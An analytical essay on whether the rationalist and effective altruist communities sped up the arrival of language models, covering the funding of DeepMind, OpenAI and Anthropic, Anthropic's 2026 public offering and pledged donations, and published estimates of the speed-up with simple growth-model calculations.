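In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist, was looking for money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Few people were interested in AI then. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, and that Hassabis won Thiel's attention at a cocktail party by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became the first major backers of Hassabis's company, DeepMind.

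LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, places the meeting at Yudkowsky's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had started the summit in 2006 to discuss machines that might outthink people. Both versions could be right if the party was one of the events around the summit.

Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg had closer ties to Yudkowsky's circle. A commenter on *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities* notes that Legg took part in the 2010 summit, commented on the blog where Yudkowsky then published, and won a cash prize from Yudkowsky's organisation, which later became MIRI. A review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, describes Legg as Hassabis's link to that circle. But Legg also wrote a doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in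 2008. The commenter doubts that Yudkowsky's circle influenced Legg, and thinks they all came out of the same milieu.

Hassabis said he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, so he would probably have reached him without Yudkowsky's introduction. Finding another rich investor who took AGI seriously in 2010 would have been harder. Thiel had been supporting Yudkowsky's conference for years, and if that was where he became interested in AGI, Yudkowsky's ideas did more for DeepMind than his introduction did. Other support was possible, though. Vicarious, the AI company with Moskovitz on its board, also started in 2010, aiming to build human-like intelligence, and eventually raised about $250 million from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others. It never became a leading developer of LLMs, so having an ambitious goal and rich backers was not enough.

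Jaan Tallinn missed DeepMind's first funding round, invested in the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, according to his correction to a post called *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. At the $650 million Google offered for DeepMind, his stake would have been worth about $6.5 million.

Rationalists and effective altruists overlap but are distinct groups. Metz and colleagues describe Yudkowsky's community as "Rationalists or, in later years, effective altruists", which makes them sound like one group that changed its name. Effective altruism did not yet have a name in 2010, so none of the first-round money can count as effective altruist money.

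Around 2012 Hassabis attracted another investor, Musk, by talking about the dangers of AI. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow them there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. This is a good example of Habryka's point that talk of AI risk makes people want to take part in building AI.

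By the end of 2012, Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. Its founders asked for a ban on military uses and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Zuckerberg offered them more money but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google. The founders' beliefs evidently affected the terms of the sale, but they also needed computing power. According to another *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Hassabis turned down a bid from Musk mainly because Google could credibly promise enough of it.

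### Why Altman and Musk started OpenAI

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk on 25 May 2015. When Altman sent a detailed proposal on 24 June, Musk answered, "Agree on all". Metz and colleagues begin the story of OpenAI a month later, at Musk's birthday party in July, where Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines. Musk later called this "the last straw". The quarrel may have made him more determined, but he had already agreed to Altman's proposal.

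The emails show fear of both AI and a competitor. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement", but he also wanted somebody other than Google to build powerful AI first. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI had to hire the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind". Any business rival might have written the remark about hiring, but the stress had more to do with Musk's belief that DeepMind could end up ruling the world.

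If DeepMind provoked Musk and Altman into starting OpenAI, then Yudkowsky's introduction in 2010 may have contributed to both companies. For LLMs to have depended on it, however, DeepMind must have needed the introduction, OpenAI must have needed DeepMind as a rival, and LLMs must have needed OpenAI. Suppose each of these has a 60 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all three are true is then only

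0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.22, or 22 per cent

The 60 per cent is invented, but the chance falls in the same way whatever the exact figures are.

OpenAI's mission was also worth money, because it helped attract researchers who could earn more elsewhere. In February 2016 Greg Brockman sent Musk a list of what rivals were paying or offering.

| Researcher | Rival's pay or offer, per year |
|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | about $1.25 million, a spoken offer from Facebook |
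| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in shares |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 at Google, mostly in shares |
| John Schulman | $250,000, an offer from DeepMind |

OpenAI was offering new recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus that they could take as shares in start-ups. If ten researchers had each accepted $450,000 a year less than a rival would pay, OpenAI would have saved $4.5 million a year, nearly half of one instalment of the later Open Philanthropy grant. The real saving was probably smaller, because Schulman's alternative was no better paid and Brockman thought the shares might eventually be worth several times the bonus.

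Conviction couldn't replace money altogether. Tulloch worried about the pay cut, and when Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing huge counteroffers, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk told Brockman to spend whatever it took. At this stage the money came from Musk and other founding donors.

The emails also show that OpenAI was far from planning a chatbot. Ilya Sutskever told Musk that AI researchers still lacked key ideas and were "doing pretty badly with language right now". Fear of AI and of Google can explain why the founders wanted a strong laboratory, but not why it chose language models two years later.

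### Whose ideas were they?

Altman was thinking about superintelligence before he wrote to Musk. According to NonZero Newsletter, he worried in a 2015 blog post that a superintelligent machine might discard the human species. He also hoped that one could help people upload their minds and "live forever in computers". In his posts on machine intelligence that year, he recommended *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about how such machines could escape human control. He thanked Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, for reading drafts. So people from EA and rationalist circles were discussing AI risk with him two years before Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI any money.

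In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) reports the remark and the suspicion that Altman was trolling. Altman had a motive to tease Yudkowsky, who had spent about two decades warning that AGI could wipe out humanity. Taken literally, the remark would also rank Yudkowsky above the inventors of the transformer. But it is partly right, because Yudkowsky did help DeepMind find money.

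Altman also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. Altman is the best source on what influenced him, but he was recalling a decision from eight years earlier. In a May 2015 email to Musk, he gave competition with Google as the reason to act. The two accounts could both be true if Yudkowsky had convinced him that AGI was possible and dangerous, and Google's lead then made acting seem urgent.

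Yudkowsky's influence is distinct from EA's. He was writing about the dangers of AI in the early 2000s, and Bostrom's book came out a year before Open Philanthropy's first AI safety grant. Effective altruists took many of their ideas about AI from the two men. The Spectator exaggerates, though, when it describes Yudkowsky as a key thinker motivating the movement and its founders, since Toby Ord and William MacAskill began with global poverty. If nobody had started EA, Yudkowsky and Bostrom would probably still have published their arguments, and Altman and Musk could still have read them.

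Founders could also have picked up the same worry from several people. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* credits Yudkowsky with helping to persuade Musk, while Metz and colleagues credit Hassabis's remark about Mars. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023) points to a 2015 conference that Musk attended before co-founding OpenAI, held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. But Musk had invested in DeepMind well before then, so the conference can't have been what first made him take AI seriously. As with money, removing one of these influences might have changed little, because the others could have been enough.

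### How the movement sent people to the labs

EA probably did more to turn these ideas into careers than to originate them. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do the most good with their careers. A student who took AI risk seriously could read its advice, perhaps get a grant or fellowship to train, and find a job at a lab through its recommendations. The lab then paid the salary, so a non-profit could affect how a company spent millions of dollars of other people's money.

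Remmelt's list of ways the safety community supported AI labs includes job recommendations from 80,000 Hours, research training at AI Safety Camp, and public intellectuals from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute who took jobs at DeepMind. The newer fellowships, such as MATS, came too late to help with GPT-3. Any early effect must have come mainly through career advice, friendships and the approval that Open Philanthropy seemed to give OpenAI when it funded the lab.

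Ryan Greenblatt, who defended the OpenAI grant, made the boldest estimate of such recruits' effect. He guessed in comments on Remmelt's post that people with EA or longtermist motives who worked at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. (Longtermists believe that improving the far future is a key moral priority.) He thought the money had a tiny effect by comparison, because the staff's work was worth so much more than $30 million. He added that the grant wasn't the reason most of them worked at OpenAI or stayed there.

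Greenblatt gave no calculation, and said his estimate was higher than those of other people he talked to. Its accuracy depends on his guess about who would have done the work instead. One reader was surprised that hiring effective altruists rather than other people could make such a difference. OpenAI would have filled most of the vacancies, and many of the missing researchers would have gone to Google or DeepMind. The effect could reach three years only if at least a few of them did something their replacements would not have done. Dario Amodei is the most plausible example, because he pushed for GPT-3 when many colleagues were sceptical.

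Even if Greenblatt is right about the staff, his figures don't quite show that the grant had a tiny effect on speed. The grant may not have brought in most of them, but it could have brought in some. One critic of the grant, judging from conferences and job boards, thought that Open Philanthropy's relationship with OpenAI had led people to work there. Suppose it accounted for a tenth of the staff Greenblatt had in mind, and that each of them contributed equally:

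0.1 × 6 months = 0.6 months
0.1 × 36 months = 3.6 months

On these assumptions, the grant would have brought AI forward by between two and a half weeks and three and a half months, even if OpenAI had spent none of it. If the recruits it attracted were easy to replace, the figure would be close to zero. We can't fully separate the effect of the people from that of the money without knowing who joined because of the grant.

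### Does a shared ideology explain the race to build AGI?

Timnit Gebru, a former Google computer scientist, and Émile Torres made the best-known academic case for the influence of ideas in a 2024 paper. They grouped seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Followers of the older movements look forward to people using technology to overcome the limits of human biology, or to machines becoming far more intelligent than people.

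DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises the paper's argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. According to the paper, the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI go back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. The paper also argues that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while their makers use the language of safety to avoid accountability. Torres states the causal claim more directly in a later reference article, *TESCREAL*, which describes the paper as arguing that the AGI race "emerged out of" the TESCREAL movement, which dates back to the early 1990s.

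*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) draws on the writings of the movements' leaders, reporting on their financial ties, and secondary histories. This evidence can show that founders held the movements' beliefs and that believers gave them money. DeepMind is a good example, since its founders met Thiel through Yudkowsky. Altman's hope of living forever in a computer is another, though it has much more to do with transhumanism than with effective altruism.

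But the same evidence would exist even if the beliefs had made little difference. People who already wanted to build thinking machines would go to conferences about them, befriend others who went and adopt a philosophy that made their work sound important. The eugenics argument is even less relevant to the causal question, because two movements can share ancestors without one having caused the other, and tracing an idea's origins doesn't show what would have happened without it.

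Gebru and Torres could answer that the common cause was transhumanism, which is part of their TESCREAL bundle. If it inspired Yudkowsky, Legg and Thiel alike, it may have led to both the warnings and the companies. This is a good answer, but it makes their thesis less useful for judging effective altruism, because the bundle includes six other movements, some of which were around when Legg and Hassabis started DeepMind. Their paper is also about the race to AGI, and a company can build an LLM for translation or search without wanting AGI.

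### Who was building neural networks anyway?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, was promoting neural networks years before Torres's starting date for the TESCREAL movement. Wright (2026) recalls interviewing him for an article published in the winter of 1984, when Hinton was already arguing that the strength of these networks would come from many simple units working at once.

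In 2012 Hinton and two graduate students, one of them Ilya Sutskever, built the image recognition network that revived the field. Baidu offered the three $12 million to join. Hinton then held an auction among Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind. DeepMind soon dropped out, and Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million so that the three could work for Google. Google, an ordinary technology company that wanted better products, paid about 20 times what Thiel and his firm had put into DeepMind two years earlier.

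Profit has remained a powerful motive even at companies that talk about benefiting humanity. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits, a goal companies can have without any ideology.

Companies spend most readily on things that somebody has already shown to work. In early 2022, Bill Gates told Altman and Brockman that he doubted large language models could work, although GPT-3 was nearly two years old and Microsoft had invested about $3 billion in OpenAI. He said he would stay sceptical until one could do something like pass an advanced school biology test. That August, OpenAI showed him GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right. Gates no longer ran Microsoft, but if he was still unconvinced in 2022, the people who bet on language models before 2020 must have needed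 some reason to believe in them other than proof that they worked. Amodei, who led the work on GPT-3, had ties to effective altruism, and Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had come from Hinton's laboratory.

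## Did effective altruist investors make Anthropic possible?

Amodei left OpenAI around the end of 2020, about half a year after it published GPT-3. Early in 2021 he started Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues. Anthropic's investors can't have caused LLMs to exist, since OpenAI had already built them. But the first investors may have changed how quickly better models followed and how safe they were. Effective altruists supplied a much larger share of Anthropic's early money than of OpenAI's.

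### Who paid for it?

Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million first round in May 2021. Anthropic (2021) also named Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as investors. The center, a non-profit with ties to effective altruism, later became Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum. Other investors, such as former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, came from outside the movement. Anthropic didn't publish individual amounts, so the movement's share of this round is unknown.

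The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million, about $500 million of it from FTX and Alameda. It was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder and then the movement's best-known donor. Anthropic named his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh among the other investors. FTX and Alameda alone supplied about 71 per cent of the first $704 million Anthropic raised.

Much of what FTX invested belonged to its customers, so one can dispute whether its investment in Anthropic was effective altruist money. But the reason for the investment matters more here than the source of the money, and Bankman-Fried's beliefs about AI were probably part of that reason.

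Ordinary companies and investors supplied nearly all of Anthropic's funding after 2022. Amazon's first payment was $1.25 billion in 2023, when Anthropic had about 160 employees, according to *Anthropic创纪录IPO* (凤凰网, 2026). The later stakes in the table come from Anthropic's final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The total for the public offering comes from *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

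| Investor | Date | Amount | Share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 2021 | $124 million | not public |
| FTX and Alameda | 2022 | about $500 million | about 8% in 2024 |
| Amazon | 2023 to 2026 | about $18 billion | 14.6% after the offering |
| Google | 2023 to 2026 | about $33 billion | 13.4% after the offering |
| Buyers in the public offering | November 2026 | about $93.5 billion | about 8% |

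Google's share of Anthropic has hardly changed in recent years. Google owned 14 per cent, according to filings from an antitrust case against the company, which Siegler discusses in *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake*.

FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic stake in 2024. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the price at $884 million, but that covered only about two-thirds of the shares. The estate sold the rest for $452 million a few months later, bringing its total to about 2.7 times what FTX had paid. The largest buyer was an Abu Dhabi state investment company.

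Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, before its public offering, according to the prospectus figures in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026). The first two rounds raised $704 million, so even if effective altruists had supplied all of it, their share of the total would be only 0.5 per cent. But Anthropic still had $131 billion of the total in hand. It had spent only about $10 billion more than it earned, and the first two rounds equal 7 per cent of that amount. The early money also arrived when Anthropic had nothing to sell.

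### Could the founders have raised it elsewhere?

Amodei approached Tallinn and other possible investors in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Amodei's team had an unusually strong case to make to investors because its members had worked on GPT-3, the scaling laws and learning from human preferences, and few other people had trained a model as large as GPT-3.

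Other well-known researchers have started companies to build LLMs or products based on them, mostly without effective altruist investors. Their early funding rounds give some idea of how much Anthropic could have raised without such investors.

| Company | Founders included | Date of round | Amount, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | an inventor of the transformer | September 2021 | 40 |
| Adept | two inventors of the transformer and a former OpenAI vice-president | April 2022 | 65 |
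| Inflection | a co-founder of DeepMind | May 2022 | 225 |
| Mistral | former DeepMind and Meta researchers | June 2023 | 113 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | September 2024 | 1,000 |
| Thinking Machines | OpenAI's former chief technology officer | July 2025 | 2,000 |

Before ChatGPT, investors were willing to back famous researchers, but usually with less money than afterward, when such researchers could raise $100 million or more before they had a product. Cohere's round, the closest in time to Anthropic's first, was a third of its size.

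That difference would have mattered. Cottier estimated that the computing for GPT-3, including preliminary experiments, cost $49 million. Anthropic could have paid for two such projects with $124 million and had $26 million left for salaries, but $40 million would not have covered one, though computing was getting cheaper and Cottier's estimate is rough.

FTX's money looks even harder to replace. Before ChatGPT, no other new LLM company in the table raised close to the $580 million of Anthropic's second round. Investors other than FTX and Alameda put in about $80 million of that. If the round had only matched Inflection's $225 million, Anthropic would still have needed another $145 million, or 29 per cent of what FTX and Alameda invested. Anthropic might also have turned to a cloud company earlier. Google invested about $300 million around the beginning of 2023, but by then ChatGPT had made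 investors more eager.

The early investors were also patient. When Anthropic announced its first funding round, Amodei said the company expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term". A venture capital fund might have accepted that, but it would probably have wanted a product sooner. Anthropic would most likely have existed without effective altruist investors, but as a smaller company under more pressure to sell a product.

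### Would the founders have stayed at OpenAI?

Former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei. At least nine other OpenAI employees had joined the Amodeis by June 2021, according to AI Business (*Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, 2021).

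Amodei resigned from OpenAI before he looked for investors, so a refusal from Tallinn could not have kept him there. He may still have found it easier to resign because he knew rich people who shared his worries. If he had failed to raise enough, he might have gone to Google or set up a non-profit. Open Philanthropy, another effective altruist donor, would have been an obvious funder for the non-profit.

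If the whole group had stayed at OpenAI, the next models might have come sooner, because OpenAI would have had both Microsoft's computers and many of the people who knew best how to train such models. OpenAI took almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and losing at least eleven employees probably slowed its work. But the group might also have argued inside OpenAI for slower releases, and OpenAI would have had one less rival.

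Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders decided to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that is right, Anthropic's founding may have slowed OpenAI's research at first but later sped up the release of its first popular product. The report also supports Ngo's view that the most likely rivals to ChatGPT came from people who cared about alignment.

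### Did Anthropic start a race to the top?

Anthropic said it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, once the model's abilities were closer to those of models the public could already use.

By holding Claude back, Anthropic gave up the chance to release the first popular chatbot, and ChatGPT became a household name instead. Effective altruist money probably made that decision easier, since the FTX round closed at about the same time and left the company with no urgent need for income. Still, ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so Anthropic's restraint can't have delayed such chatbots by much more than half a year. If Hao and Warzel are right, Claude made OpenAI move faster even though it was unreleased.

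Anthropic argues more broadly that a careful company can improve its rivals' behaviour. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought a "race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be safe and a careful one can succeed commercially. The best example is the policy Anthropic published in September 2023, which tied the safeguards it would use to how dangerous its models became. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Both companies had their own safety researchers and faced pressure from governments, so they might have published these frameworks anyway, but Anthropic plausibly got them to do it sooner.

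Anthropic also gave investors another place to put money into AI. Amazon had no leading model of its own and spent about $18 billion on a share of Anthropic. Without Anthropic, it might have backed another company or spent more on its own models, but it seems unlikely that all $18 billion would have gone into equally capable work. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's services and $110 billion on Amazon's over several years. Such orders encourage cloud companies to build data centres. But some of that computing power would otherwise have gone to rivals, so total spending on computing for AI has risen by less than these sums.

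Anthropic now says it wants AI development to slow down. At the public offering, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe. But Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will slow the frontier only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also found that its central business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. An outside evaluation found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

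The original case for Anthropic was that a safer company at the front would make slowing down easier. Any single company can reasonably say that stopping alone would only hand the lead to others, but this weakens that case. The safety community is divided over whether Anthropic has made slowing down easier. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". Adler was reporting their opinions, and he doesn't say how many researchers he meant.

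Two of the first investors now sound much like the critics. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a statement that Moskovitz gave *The New York Times* in November 2026: "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." He said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing". *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reported that Tallinn went further in December and called for a halt to AI training.

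Moskovitz's statement is good evidence of what he wanted, but it doesn't show what his money did. It implies that the investment failed to prevent a race. The investment also didn't give him the power to stop one, because he had been only a board observer, who attends meetings but can't vote. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders control 50.1 per cent of the shareholder vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board. Anthropic designed the trust to protect its public mission, so the founders' concerns have certainly shaped the company, but the early investors have no special say in what it does next.

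### Where is the money going now?

For most of the past decade, effective altruist donors gave money to people working on AI. Now money has begun to flow the other way. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all causes since 2014. If a tenth of the founders' pledge went to the same kinds of causes, it would exceed that total, at $11.2 billion.

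Employees and the company have made promises too. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) describes an estimate by the news site TechCrunch.

| Source | Possible donations, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of its shares | 80 |
| Employees' pledges | 23 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | 53 |
| Total | 156 |

The founders' $112 billion must be largely or wholly separate, because the estimate has only $23 billion for employees' pledges.

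Very little of this is certain. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The share price fell from $97 to about $85 on the second day of trading, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "managed to empty the safe". Nobody knows how much will go to effective altruist causes. One founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

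Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant*, cites reporting that Dario Amodei became involved with GiveWell, which recommends charities, in 2008. In 2010 he wrote a post for GiveWell's blog about which of two health charities should get his $10,000. Shultz uses this history to mock the Amodeis for denying that they are effective altruists. The history also suggests that shared ideas may partly explain both Anthropic's founding and its effective altruist funding, because Amodei held some of the movement's ideas long before he needed its money.

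The new donations are another case of reverse causation, since much of the movement's expected wealth exists only because LLMs became valuable. For example, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares, now worth billions, to an undisclosed non-profit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. The money they invested from their philanthropic fortune may therefore return to philanthropy.

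Critics worry about how this affects the movement's judgement. Williams, who wants "humanists" to lead instead, also thinks the movement is too open to handing the future to AI. If a law against training larger models cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth, it would reduce the founders' pledge by about $11 billion. A charity that expects money from the pledge therefore has a financial reason to hope the law fails, even if its staff never think about it. The likely recipients include the safety groups that could campaign for such a law.

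Moskovitz and Tallinn have shown that investors can call for a slowdown even when it might cost them or their charities billions. But both were rich before they bought shares in Anthropic. Calling for one will be harder for a small non-profit that depends on next year's donations from Anthropic's employees.

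## How much earlier might language models have arrived?

Published guesses about how far the safety movement sped up AI range from a few days to more than a decade, largely because they are about different things. Some are about one product, others about one lab's staff or the whole movement. Some are about LLMs and others about human-level AI, which might arrive on nearly the same date even if LLMs had come years later.

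Most of the guesses come from arguments on LessWrong and related forums in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Christiano and Habryka argued about ChatGPT's effect in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and readers of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* argued about the effect of the whole movement. In two other discussions, one commenter guessed at the effect of OpenAI's bet on large models, and another guessed at the effect of Anthropic's existence.

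| Whose estimate | Supposed cause | What came sooner | By how much | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | his own work at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | human-level AI | a few days | guessed share of all AI progress |
| Christiano | release of ChatGPT | human-level AI | 1 to 4 weeks | overall judgement |
| Habryka | investment and rivalry after ChatGPT | human-level AI | 8 to 16 weeks | extra investment, adjusted upwards |
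| Commenter on Anthropic | Anthropic's existence | human-level AI | 3 to 5 months | earlier release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Cottier | OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling | rivals' LLMs | about 6 months | case studies and interviews |
| Manheim's critic | early writers on AI risk | AI in general | 6 to 12 months | many others had the same opportunity |
| Greenblatt | OpenAI staff with EA motives | human-level AI | 6 months to 3 years | no calculation given |
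| Manheim | safety-minded founders | LLMs | about 3 years | invented history |
| Commenter on OpenAI | OpenAI's bets on scale and RLHF | chatbots like ChatGPT | 3 to 7 years | "eyeballing" |
| Lightcone reader | the whole movement | human-level AI | under 4 years | latecomers catch up |
| Lightcone reader | the whole movement | human-level AI | around 5 years | none given |
| Lightcone reader | the whole movement | human-level AI | 3% chance of over 10 years | hardware gets cheaper |

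Only Cottier did systematic research, and his estimate is still a judgement. Most of the others had something at stake. Christiano was defending his own work, Habryka was criticising a community he had helped to build, and the reader who guessed five years was "very angry" about it.

The world would have nothing like ChatGPT today only if language models had been delayed by more than about four years. Among the estimates for language models themselves, only the upper part of the three-to-seven-year range is that long. That range is an estimate of the effect of OpenAI's choice of research, which effective altruist donors helped to fund but did not direct. The table includes no estimate of the effect of the money alone.

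### How many weeks was ChatGPT worth?

Habryka thought ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, largely by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano found this implausible and asked him to estimate the worldwide total. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion of it going to new organisations. He thought the total could vary by half from one year to another, and that about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. For his $10 billion estimate to hold, ChatGPT, by far the biggest AI product in years, would have to account for only 8 to 20 per cent of that amount.

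Christiano had been thinking of investment more narrowly. Once he saw what the total included, he accepted that ChatGPT might have raised the total by 2 to 5 per cent. He guessed this would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks.

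He didn't show his working, but a simple model gives similar numbers. Suppose investment multiplies by 1 + *g* every year, and AI reaches a given level whenever investment reaches a given level. If something permanently raises investment by a fraction *f*, each level arrives earlier by

ln(1 + *f*) / ln(1 + *g*) years

When investment doubles every year, *g* = 1. A rise of 2 per cent then equals 0.0198 / 0.693 = 0.029 years of growth, or 1.5 weeks, and a rise of 5 per cent equals 3.7 weeks.

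| Yearly growth in investment | Speed-up from a 2% rise | From a 5% rise | From a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 weeks | 6.3 weeks | 12.3 weeks |
| 100% | 1.5 weeks | 3.7 weeks | 7.2 weeks |
| 200% | 0.9 weeks | 2.3 weeks | 4.5 weeks |

A given rise in investment matters less when investment is growing fast, because it would soon have reached the higher level anyway. The last column uses a smaller total because one commenter thought Habryka's was much too high. The commenter calculated that if four big technology companies spent $50 billion each, each could hire about 55,000 people for AI in a single year, and thought a combined total of about $50 billion was more realistic. With a smaller total, the same $10 billion is a larger share, so the speed-up is longer.

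The formula treats every dollar alike, ignores the time it takes to turn money into data centres and trained staff, and assumes that investment alone sets the pace of progress. If AI depends partly on ideas or chips that improve independently of that investment, extra money brings it forward by less. The $10 billion also might have been invested anyway. Christiano preferred to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, since he expected people to notice how good the models had become no later than the release of GPT-4, which came less than four months after ChatGPT.

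Habryka still thought the answer was 8 to 16 weeks. He believed that much of the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed directly at human-level AI, and so counted for three to five times as much as ordinary AI spending. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. To reach 8 to 16, Habryka relied on a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race, and on new investment drawing in more investment. He also worried that Microsoft and Google had joined the race, because he considered them less careful than the existing labs and expected their involvement to make regulation harder. Another commenter pointed out that very large companies often welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

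Christiano also objected more generally that if ChatGPT deserved so much credit, then so did the transformer, Google's decisions, the existence of OpenAI and many other things, and together they would explain far more investment than there was. But counterfactual effects don't have to add up to the total. If a company needed both of its founders, losing either one would have meant losing the company's whole value, so their separate effects add up to twice that value. Similarly, the estimates in the first table can't be added together, because Christiano's work was part of what OpenAI's staff did, which was part of what OpenAI did.

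The formula can also be tried on the 2017 grant. OpenAI's spending grew by 79 per cent in 2018, to $51.5 million. Without $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and with no replacement, it would have been $41.5 million, so the grant raised it by 24 per cent:

ln(1.24) / ln(1.79) = 0.37 years, or a little over four months

If other donors would have replaced two-thirds of the money, the estimate falls from four months to six weeks. If we compare the $10 million with worldwide AI investment, using McKinsey's lower figure of $26 billion and assuming that investment doubled every year, it falls to about five hours. The estimates differ so much because we assumed in the first calculation that OpenAI's spending set the pace for language models, and in the last that worldwide spending did. The four-month figure also covers only the delay in what OpenAI could afford, and Microsoft's $1 billion in 2019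 would probably have let it make up some of the lost time.

### Does an early start mean an early finish?

Under the Lightcone post, a reader asked Habryka whether by a "quite large" effect he meant six months to four years, or more than a decade. The reader could see how the movement might have brought forward the start of serious work on human-level AI by influencing companies such as DeepMind, which had made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training general models. But the reader doubted that the movement had brought forward the completion of that work by nearly as much.

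Chips would have kept improving without DeepMind or OpenAI, because people would still have bought graphics cards for video games and other industries would still have wanted better hardware. The cards on sale in 2023 would have been nearly as good as those actually sold that year, perhaps with fewer circuits designed for AI. As computing got cheaper, more people could have afforded to try training a large model, until one of them got a striking result and persuaded investors. Those who followed could then have made very fast progress, because they would have had years of unused hardware improvements to exploit.

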